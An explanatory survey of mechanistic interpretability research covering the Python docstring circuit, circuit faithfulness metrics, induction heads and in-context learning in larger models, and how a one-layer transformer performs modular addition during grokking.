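Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, started from a behaviour whose mechanism nobody knew. The model was one of Neel Nanda's toy models, trained on ordinary text and Python code. They searched for code that it predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did, and the clearest case was the docstring, a description at the top of a function that often lists the function's arguments in order. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this example, with random words in place of meaningful ones:

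```
def error(self, create, option, file, run, client, project):
    """land employment camp

    :param file: protein author
    :param run: forest degree
    :param
```

The next word should be "client". On simpler prompts, where the docstring covers the arguments from the first one on, the model was right about 75% of the time. But it could have found the answer by counting lines or by ruling out names the docstring had already used. Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments, such as "create", "option" and "project" in this prompt, so that neither shortcut works and the model has to look up "run" in the definition and predict the argument after it. On these prompts the model was right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

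They then used activation patching with three corrupted versions of each prompt. One replaced the answer in the definition with a random word, another replaced the other arguments in the definition, and the last replaced the names in the docstring. They copied values from the corrupted run into the normal one and measured how far the logit of "client" fell relative to the highest-scoring wrong name. Patching the residual stream at each layer and position showed where the important information was, and patching single heads showed which heads moved it.

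Head 1.4 below means head 4 in layer 1, with both numbers starting from zero. The main steps are:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "run" onto the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma onto "client". The position of "client" now holds a record of the argument before it.
2. At the final "param", head 1.4 works as an induction head. It attends to "run", which followed the previous "param", and copies it to the final position. Head 0.2 probably does the previous-token work for this step.
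3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 look for a definition argument whose record matches the "run" at the final position. They find "client" and copy it to the output.

The circuit needs three levels of composition because its last step looks up a token that an earlier induction head has fetched, whereas an ordinary induction head looks up the current token. In this last step, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to all the argument names and give the right one only about twice as much attention as the others, which fits the model's small average lead of 0.5 logits for the right answer.

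The three-layer model's failure was odd because three levels of composition should fit into three layers. Nanda suggested that the model might have been too narrow or trained on too little Python. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs could do the task.

### Heads with several jobs

Head 1.4 has two different roles in the circuit. To find out what determines which role it plays, Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts in which the same token came before and after three different words. When that token was "param", the head attended mainly to the word after its first occurrence, as an induction head does. When it was a comma, the head attended to the last few tokens. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start token and so did almost nothing. The current token doesn't fully determine the behaviour, because the head also acted as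 an induction head at a comma when there was an equals sign among the words.

In about 5 million attention patterns from a broad sample of training text, the head most often attended to the last few tokens, and the next most common behaviour was inactivity. Many patterns fitted none of the categories. For example, from an indented new line the head often attends to an earlier line with a bigger indent. When researchers forced the head to attend only to the start token, accuracy fell from 100% to 4% on prompts built around this indentation pattern, from 93% to 25% on induction prompts, and from 100% to 80% on prompts where the head attends to recent tokens. Someone who had studied the head only on docstrings would have missed its role in indentation.

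At the final position, head 1.4 attends more to "run" than to "file", the earlier of the two names, although both follow a "param". Swapping the two names' position vectors hardly changed its attention. The information about which name is more recent comes instead from head 0.4, which gives all tokens roughly equal scores. A head can't attend to later tokens, so each token gets about 5% of such a head's attention at position 20 and about 2.5% at position 40, and the size of the share indicates how far along the text the current token is. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, head 1.4's attention changed accordingly.

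Head 0.5 resembles the heads in the Redwood model that attend to copies of the current token. Patching it at one position could change the logit difference by up to 1.1, but making it attend only to the current token lowered the difference by less than 0.1, so it does little more than transform that token's embedding. Head 1.2 has a smaller role. It seems to keep the model from repeating "run" by reducing how much heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to names in the docstring.

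To test whether these eight heads are enough, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all other heads with values from corrupted prompts. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 17% for guessing and 56% for the full model, so the circuit recovered 64% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Adding head 1.0 raised accuracy to 48%, and also adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model. This is possible because some of the full model's heads lower its accuracy on this task. Removing just heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%.

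### What a faithfulness score means

Researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task, and they usually measure this by ablating everything else. It is hard to say what score is good enough. A few months after causal scrubbing was published, its co-author Buck Shlegeris said he was confused about what the numbers mean. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the scores were much lower, and nobody knew whether a partly correct explanation would help make AI safe. Shlegeris later wrote that Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability because of results like these. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and thinks researchers should judge methods by whether they help with some practical task.

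Even a score of 100% can be wrong. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. Suppose the hypothesis is that the program ignores this last number, which is false. Causal scrubbing then replaces it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
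|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Looking at the cases individually would reveal the problem. This cancellation is more likely when a model already makes many errors, because the swaps can then correct some of them.

A circuit's score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues retested the docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak had described as connections between heads at particular tokens but tested only as a list of heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections, the circuit scored much higher with average values as replacements than with values from corrupted prompts. It scored poorly when they kept its heads active only at the specified tokens, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions.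 The probability of the right answer also varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

Some of these disagreements have no correct resolution, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection seem irrelevant, while replacing it with zero removes the position information and makes the connection seem essential. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

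A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, if the rest of the model can produce the behaviour too. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore measures both faithfulness and *kill*, the effect of patching the circuit itself. A circuit can also score well only because it includes a large part of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checks for this by comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and each circuit beats all 100. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections, and the docstring circuit passes.

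A simpler weakness of accuracy is that a circuit can score about the same as the full model while getting different prompts right. This matters for a model that is wrong on 44% of docstring prompts. The version with 11 heads scored 58% and the full model 56%, but with those scores, both could be right on as few as 14% of the prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead measures how often a circuit makes the same choice as the full model, so a circuit's score rises when it reproduces the model's mistakes and falls when it corrects them.

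## Induction heads in larger language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to extend a toy-model circuit to large models. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They looked for evidence in 34 models, the largest with 40 layers.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" redefines induction heads by their behaviour, because they couldn't be worked out from the weights of models with MLP layers. When the input is a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). In small attention-only models, scores for these two behaviours agreed well with measures computed from the weights. For larger models, the paper relies mostly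 on observations of the heads forming during training.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines a model's in-context learning score as its loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. The loss is 0.4 nats lower with the extra context, which means the model gives the right token about 49% more probability.

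Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to solve the next one. Olsson and colleagues preferred to measure in-context learning by the loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they noted that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. Much of the later disagreement about induction heads comes from this choice of measure.

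### The phase change

Early in training, the extra context was worth less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens this rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump there, which is remarkable because the curve averages over so many different predictions. Models with one layer showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. (Their description of the small models puts it at 1 to 3 billion tokens instead.)

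The predictions changed as expected from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the last token of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, since the name appears several times. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

This evidence shows that the two changes happen together, but there are other possible explanations. The models may be learning to compose heads in general at this point, in which case induction heads would be only one of several new mechanisms. The timing is also less precise for the large models, because the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 for each small model.

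Surprisingly, the score after the phase change is about the same for a two-layer model as for the largest one. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, long before token 50. Predictions at token 50 keep improving during training, so a further gain of 0.4 nats probably gets harder to achieve. The mechanism behind that gain may therefore change even while the score stays constant.

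### Smeared keys

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Instead of relying on a previous-token head, the modified model mixes each key with the one before:

k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

The keys on the right are the ordinary ones. Each head learns its own number α, and the logistic function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.1 and the text is "Doctor Smith and Doctor", the key at "Smith" is 90% the key of "Doctor", so the second "Doctor" attends strongly to "Smith". The values are not mixed, so the head still copies "Smith", and induction now needs only one layer.

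With these smeared keys, a one-layer model went through the phase change, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. If induction were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might still have come at the usual time. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although smeared keys give a head information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and that larger models might also have other mechanisms.

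A small follow-up experiment shows that models can reach a similar loss on such a task and still work differently. Its texts consisted of a block of six random letters, repeated four times. A one-layer model with smeared keys reached a test loss of 1.24 nats and an ordinary two-layer model 1.40. Both then got texts that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, which never happened in training. This table shows their loss on two possible continuations:

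| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Guessing at random among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26, so the two-layer model gave almost no probability to the second continuation, while the one-layer smeared-key model slightly favoured it. The attention patterns suggest that this is because the two-layer model mostly attends to the first copy of the next letter, and the one-layer model to a recent one. In training, both strategies give the same answer.

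### Ablations, and how strong the evidence is

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations. In each one, Olsson and colleagues set a single head's output to zero but left the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

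Ablating most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. Some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from repetition. If ablation makes a model worse at using general knowledge, repetition can improve its predictions more, and the gap between tokens 50 and 500 grows. As in the tests on the two-layer model, freezing the attention patterns also hides most of what previous-token heads contribute.

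In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a different test on two-layer attention-only models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a pattern that attends only to the previous token kept 99% of that head's effect on the loss. A similarly idealised pattern for the induction head kept about 65%. Letting that pattern match two tokens instead of one added 10 percentage points.

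Nobody ran the ablations on the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes more computation. By the paper's estimate, the total computation grows with the 1.33 power of the number of parameters, so testing a model 1,000 times larger would take about 10,000 times as much.

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the modest claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and the ambitious claim that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, they rated it strong and causal for the modest claim but only medium for the ambitious one, because some in-context learning could come from attention and MLP layers working together. For large models, they rated the evidence for both claims medium. The evidence for the ambitious claim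 was correlational, while the modest claim also had some mechanistic evidence.

Their case for large models therefore rested partly on continuity. Large and small models go through the same phase change and end up with similar scores, and the measurements show no point where a different mechanism takes over. But large models have many more heads, and the researchers thought the most compelling alternative was that other kinds of composition form at the same time and, above some size, matter more than induction.

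### Heads that translate and match patterns

It isn't obvious that a head that copies repeated tokens could help with anything more abstract. Olsson and colleagues looked for examples in their largest model. Their paper lists its size as 13 billion parameters in most places and 12 billion in one.

A head in layer 7 helps with translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends from each word to the word in the earlier sentences whose meaning should come next, even where the word order differs. It also behaves as an induction head on random tokens, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20, and it doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

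Another head matches patterns. The model read lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. It often skipped lines that shared a word but had the wrong type. The paper's table lists this head in layer 8, but the text puts it in layer 26.

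Both heads seem to perform the looser kind of induction that the Redwood team suspected in its small model, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. Copying could be a special case of this, like translating English into English. Or the same head could copy when it reads token embeddings and do something more abstract when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may have similar vectors. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right. It also presents only a few example heads, which can't show what share of in-context learning such heads perform.

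### Function-vector heads

A model can't correctly complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by copying, because the answer, "Cairo", doesn't appear in it. Two research groups had found that language models contain function vectors, compact representations of a task that can make a model perform it without examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

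To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, giving prompts like "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", and inserted the head's average output from the correct prompts. The head's score is

f(shuffled prompt, with the average output inserted) − f(shuffled prompt)

where f is the model's output for the right answer. If inserting the average makes "Cairo" more likely, the head carries information about the task.

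In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap between the two top groups was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related, because a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

Ablations of induction heads are easy to misread because some of these heads are also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell, as earlier studies had found. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

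In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the few-shot result. The gap narrowed in larger models. The loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues measured, therefore does depend on induction heads, but it is a poor guide to few-shot learning.

In the smallest models, neither kind had more effect on the loss difference than random heads. This seems inconsistent with the earlier ablations in small models, but those had their clearest effects in models without MLPs. Sparing 2% of heads is also a crude rule in a model with only 48.

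### Induction heads that change jobs

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through the training of seven Pythia models, using snapshots that the developers had published. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

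Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple rule that a head learns first and later replaces with something more useful. Few-shot accuracy fits this explanation, since it starts to improve when induction heads appear and keeps rising afterwards. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Yin and Steinhardt also considered that function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, in which case their induction scores would fall only because their attention becomes more varied. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of removing function-vector heads that do little induction.

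They suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could predict, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. They called the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once.

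By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% below the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens does not fully explain this gap. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for a model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out, and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

Few-shot learning persisted even though the phase change disappeared. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded such cases, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The difference was greatest on tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, apparently because it had been copying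 answers from the examples.

The Hapax model's lead on the second test may overstate its ability. It is trained to predict the cases where a pattern breaks, and the researchers noticed that it became less likely to repeat ordinary text. This helps on prompts that never contain the right answer. The safer conclusion is that few-shot learning survived with much less copying. The model also developed function-vector heads.

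This shows that few-shot learning can develop without the sudden transition. It doesn't entirely rule out the stepping-stone idea, because the Hapax model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, and a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss difference using only tokens that induction couldn't predict. On those tokens, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement and did not differ significantly from the Hapax model. So the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues saw was probably mostly in copying. Copying helps predict text, which often repeats itself, but it is much narrower than the term "in-context learning" suggests.

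### How many heads induction takes

The basic circuit exists in larger models. Tom Lieberum reported in another comment on the 2022 paper that heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo fit the behavioural definition of an induction head. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted induction heads in several models with up to about a billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token).

Xu's test texts contain 256 tokens, mostly random filler. A pair of tokens, A B, appears once, and the text ends with another A. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if, at the final A, it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would. Xu then removed these heads together and measured how often the model still predicted B.

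| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads | Accuracy | After removing them | After removing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters had three to six induction heads, depending on the threshold for counting a head as one. The number of heads needed for induction therefore doesn't seem to grow in proportion to model size.

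Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in each of the three billion-parameter models also reduced accuracy to zero or close to it. This is consistent with induction in these models having the same two parts as in the two-layer model, although the ablation shows only that the second part depends on the first, not how.

The models were hardly ever right to begin with, so the table shows the loss of an ability they barely had. The ordinary billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained correctly continued a repeated random sequence more than 90% of the time, but that sequence was 25 tokens long, while Xu's texts give the model only one matching token. Larger models may need a longer match before they copy with confidence, as the induction heads in small models partly do.

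The counts also depend on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, a threshold of 50 gives 3 heads, 30 gives 6, and 10 gives 11. Removing random heads is also an unreliable comparison in this model. When Xu repeated one such removal with different random choices, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, against 4.05% for the intact model. Removing heads can apparently improve induction greatly, perhaps by eliminating something that competes with it.

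In a similar test on ordinary text, removing the four OLMoE heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, measured at positions where the next token had appeared before.

### The circuit's heads change during training

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied the same test to ten snapshots of each billion-parameter model. In Pythia 1B, the circuit appeared between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, which is consistent with the phase change in Anthropic's models. In OLMo 1B, the first heads passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens. OLMoE already had a circuit in its earliest public snapshot, at 20 billion tokens.

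The heads in the circuit then changed. Of the heads in the first or final circuit, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two heads that were initially the strongest induction heads gave the right token 165 and 156 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1, and other heads had taken over. In OLMo, the circuit changed only because more heads joined it late.

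Some of the heads that left the circuit became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others began to attend to the earlier copy of the current token itself. These still mattered for induction, so counting only the heads that attend to the token after that copy misses part of the circuit.

Yin and Steinhardt's heads also changed function during training, and both results support the earlier concern about the constant score. A model can keep performing induction about equally well while the heads responsible for it change. A head identified as an induction head early in training may no longer be one at the end.

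### Transplanting an induction circuit

Researchers can test what the circuit contributes more directly by putting it into a model that lacks it. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Reset*, using 12-layer models with 127 million parameters. They studied pre-pretraining, a short first round of training that can make the main training more efficient. Between the two rounds, they replaced the tokeniser, the embeddings and the output layer, so any benefit had to come from the remaining layers.

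The benefit was large at first. After 10 million words of English in the main training, models that had first trained on other English text had up to 45% lower perplexity than models that started from random weights. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 45% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.6 nats. Training first on German or Turkish worked almost as well, lowering perplexity by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit didn't come from knowledge of English.

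The researchers then copied only the induction circuit from a pre-pretrained model into a randomly initialized one. After 30 million words, this gave 79% of the full benefit. Copying the first layer with six random heads instead gave 37%. When they kept the rest of the pre-pretrained model but replaced the circuit with random weights, only 6% of the benefit remained.

They also built a circuit by hand, using measurements of the pre-pretrained model but none of its weights. It gave 102% of the benefit, which matches the full benefit within the variation between runs. This is strong causal evidence that the early advantage comes from the circuit's function and not from some other property of trained weights.

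The circuit is more complicated than the one in an attention-only model, which has no MLPs. It consists of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the whole first layer, and makes up 7.7% of the model's parameters. The MLP in the first layer adds nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this vector to attend by position alone. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, one head's attention to the previous token fell from 99% to 3%. When they replaced the output with its average instead, the head worked perfectly.

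The advantage also fades with training. The random models formed their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the head start from English was only about 1%. Having the circuit early saves a model the time needed to learn it. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their experiment can't show whether the transplanted circuit helps with few-shot learning.

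## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

The circuits described so far mostly look up and copy tokens. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does a calculation, modular addition. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

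The model adds two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. Its prompt has three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and it predicts the answer at the equals sign. Unlike the attention-only models, it has an MLP layer of 512 neurons after its four attention heads. Each number is a single token, so nothing in the untrained model encodes that 5 comes after 4.

### Grokking

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the model on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised answers. They kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the same pairs (epochs), accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers.

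### Adding angles

The trained model represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It determines how far around the circle each number lies from the one before. For the numbers a and b, the model does the following:

1. The embedding represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb).
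2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
 which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. The model does this for several frequencies and adds the results to get the logit of c.

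On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, so its cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.866. The number 3 is at 90°, which gives 0 and 1. Step 2 then gives

cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sine of the sum = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. In step 3, the answer 1 gets a score of 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1. Subtracting 12 is unnecessary because angles repeat every 360°.

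With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would beat its closest rivals by only about 0.0015, which is why the model uses several frequencies. The main model in the paper uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This table gives the score at each frequency for answers that are off by 0, 1, 8 and 16, and the total if all frequencies count equally. (The trained model weights them somewhat differently.)

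| Answer is off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as well as the right one, but k = 35 rules it out. Only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

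Step 2 requires multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values. At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between the two numbers, and the share that goes to a is roughly

0.5 + γ [cos(w(a + θ)) − cos(w(b + θ))]

where γ and θ are constants for that head. The values are waves as well, so the head's output contains products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Two of the four heads work this way. The other two have nearly identical OV weights and opposite attention patterns, so together they give a and b equal weight, and their effect is to make the waves larger. Most of the neurons then compute products of waves at a single frequency.

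### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. For 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies, and a random embedding would contain all of them. In the trained embedding, only six are large, and later parts of the model use five of those. The matrix of weights connecting the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

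Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the model:

| Change | Loss on unseen pairs (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the 10 directions of MLP activity for the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those 10 directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73 nats, so the model does worse than guessing without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the full model. This is a much better result than the 89% that Redwood Research's best hypothesis recovered for induction heads, although the task is far narrower. The ablations show that the model depends on these frequencies and that the neurons contain the products it needs, but not exactly how the ReLU produces the final sines and cosines.

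Four more models with different random starting weights used the same method, with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from model to model. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency k only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so no frequency is better than another for this task. The method also appeared in models with two layers, in models that added modulo 53 or 109, and in every other model that generalised after training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

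### Watching the circuit form

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier snapshots of the model, from when it still failed on unseen pairs. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only the waves in a + b at the five frequencies, and it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing just those frequencies from the logits. It stays low for a model that has only memorised its training pairs, because such a model barely depends on the five frequencies.

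Training had three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell. The model was memorising.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed low, so the model relied more and more on the circuit. The restricted loss began to fall. The loss on unseen pairs hardly changed.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped. The weights also shrank sharply, as the model lost the parts it had used for memorising.

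The circuit therefore formed well before test accuracy jumped. During the second phase, the memorising parts still added noise to the logits on unseen pairs, which hid the improvement.

Weight decay probably explains why the model switched from memorising to using the circuit. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, while the circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the circuit can get the training answers right with less weight than memorising needs. Without weight decay or another method that discourages overfitting, the models did not grok. Models trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% still had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

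Barez and colleagues describe later work by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. This theory predicted that a model could lose its ability to generalise if it trained further on too few examples ("ungrokking"), and that it could generalise only partly if the number of examples was near the threshold ("semi-grokking"). Experiments confirmed both predictions.

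Grokking differs from the phase change in which induction heads form. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model to continue repeated random sequences. With new sequences at every step, the loss still dropped suddenly, but on training and test data together. With the same 512 examples used over and over, the test loss improved much later than the training loss. Limited data therefore seems to cause the delay in test improvement but not the sudden drop in loss.

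One limitation of these progress measures is that the researchers chose the five frequencies by examining the finished model. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. They suggest computing the excluded loss for every possible frequency and taking the largest. This doesn't require knowing the final frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the model will use waves. It may also matter which weights one examines, since studies of modular addition usually see circles in the last layer's weights before the embeddings settle into circles, according to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026).

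### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the method above the Clock and reported that very similar models learn a different one. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, including a standard transformer and one with its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. A head in the second model can't multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, but the model still got every answer right.

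Its method, which they called the Pizza, starts with the same circles. The model then averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On the 12-hour clock, all these pairs add up to 1:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 30° |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 390° = 30° |

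The midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has a different line, so the lines divide the circle into slices. Doubling the line's angle gives the answer. For example, on a circle with 12 positions, a line at 15° doubles to 30°, which is the position of 1. The model can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

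The Pizza fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. The formulas for the logits at one frequency reflect this:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the model less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle.

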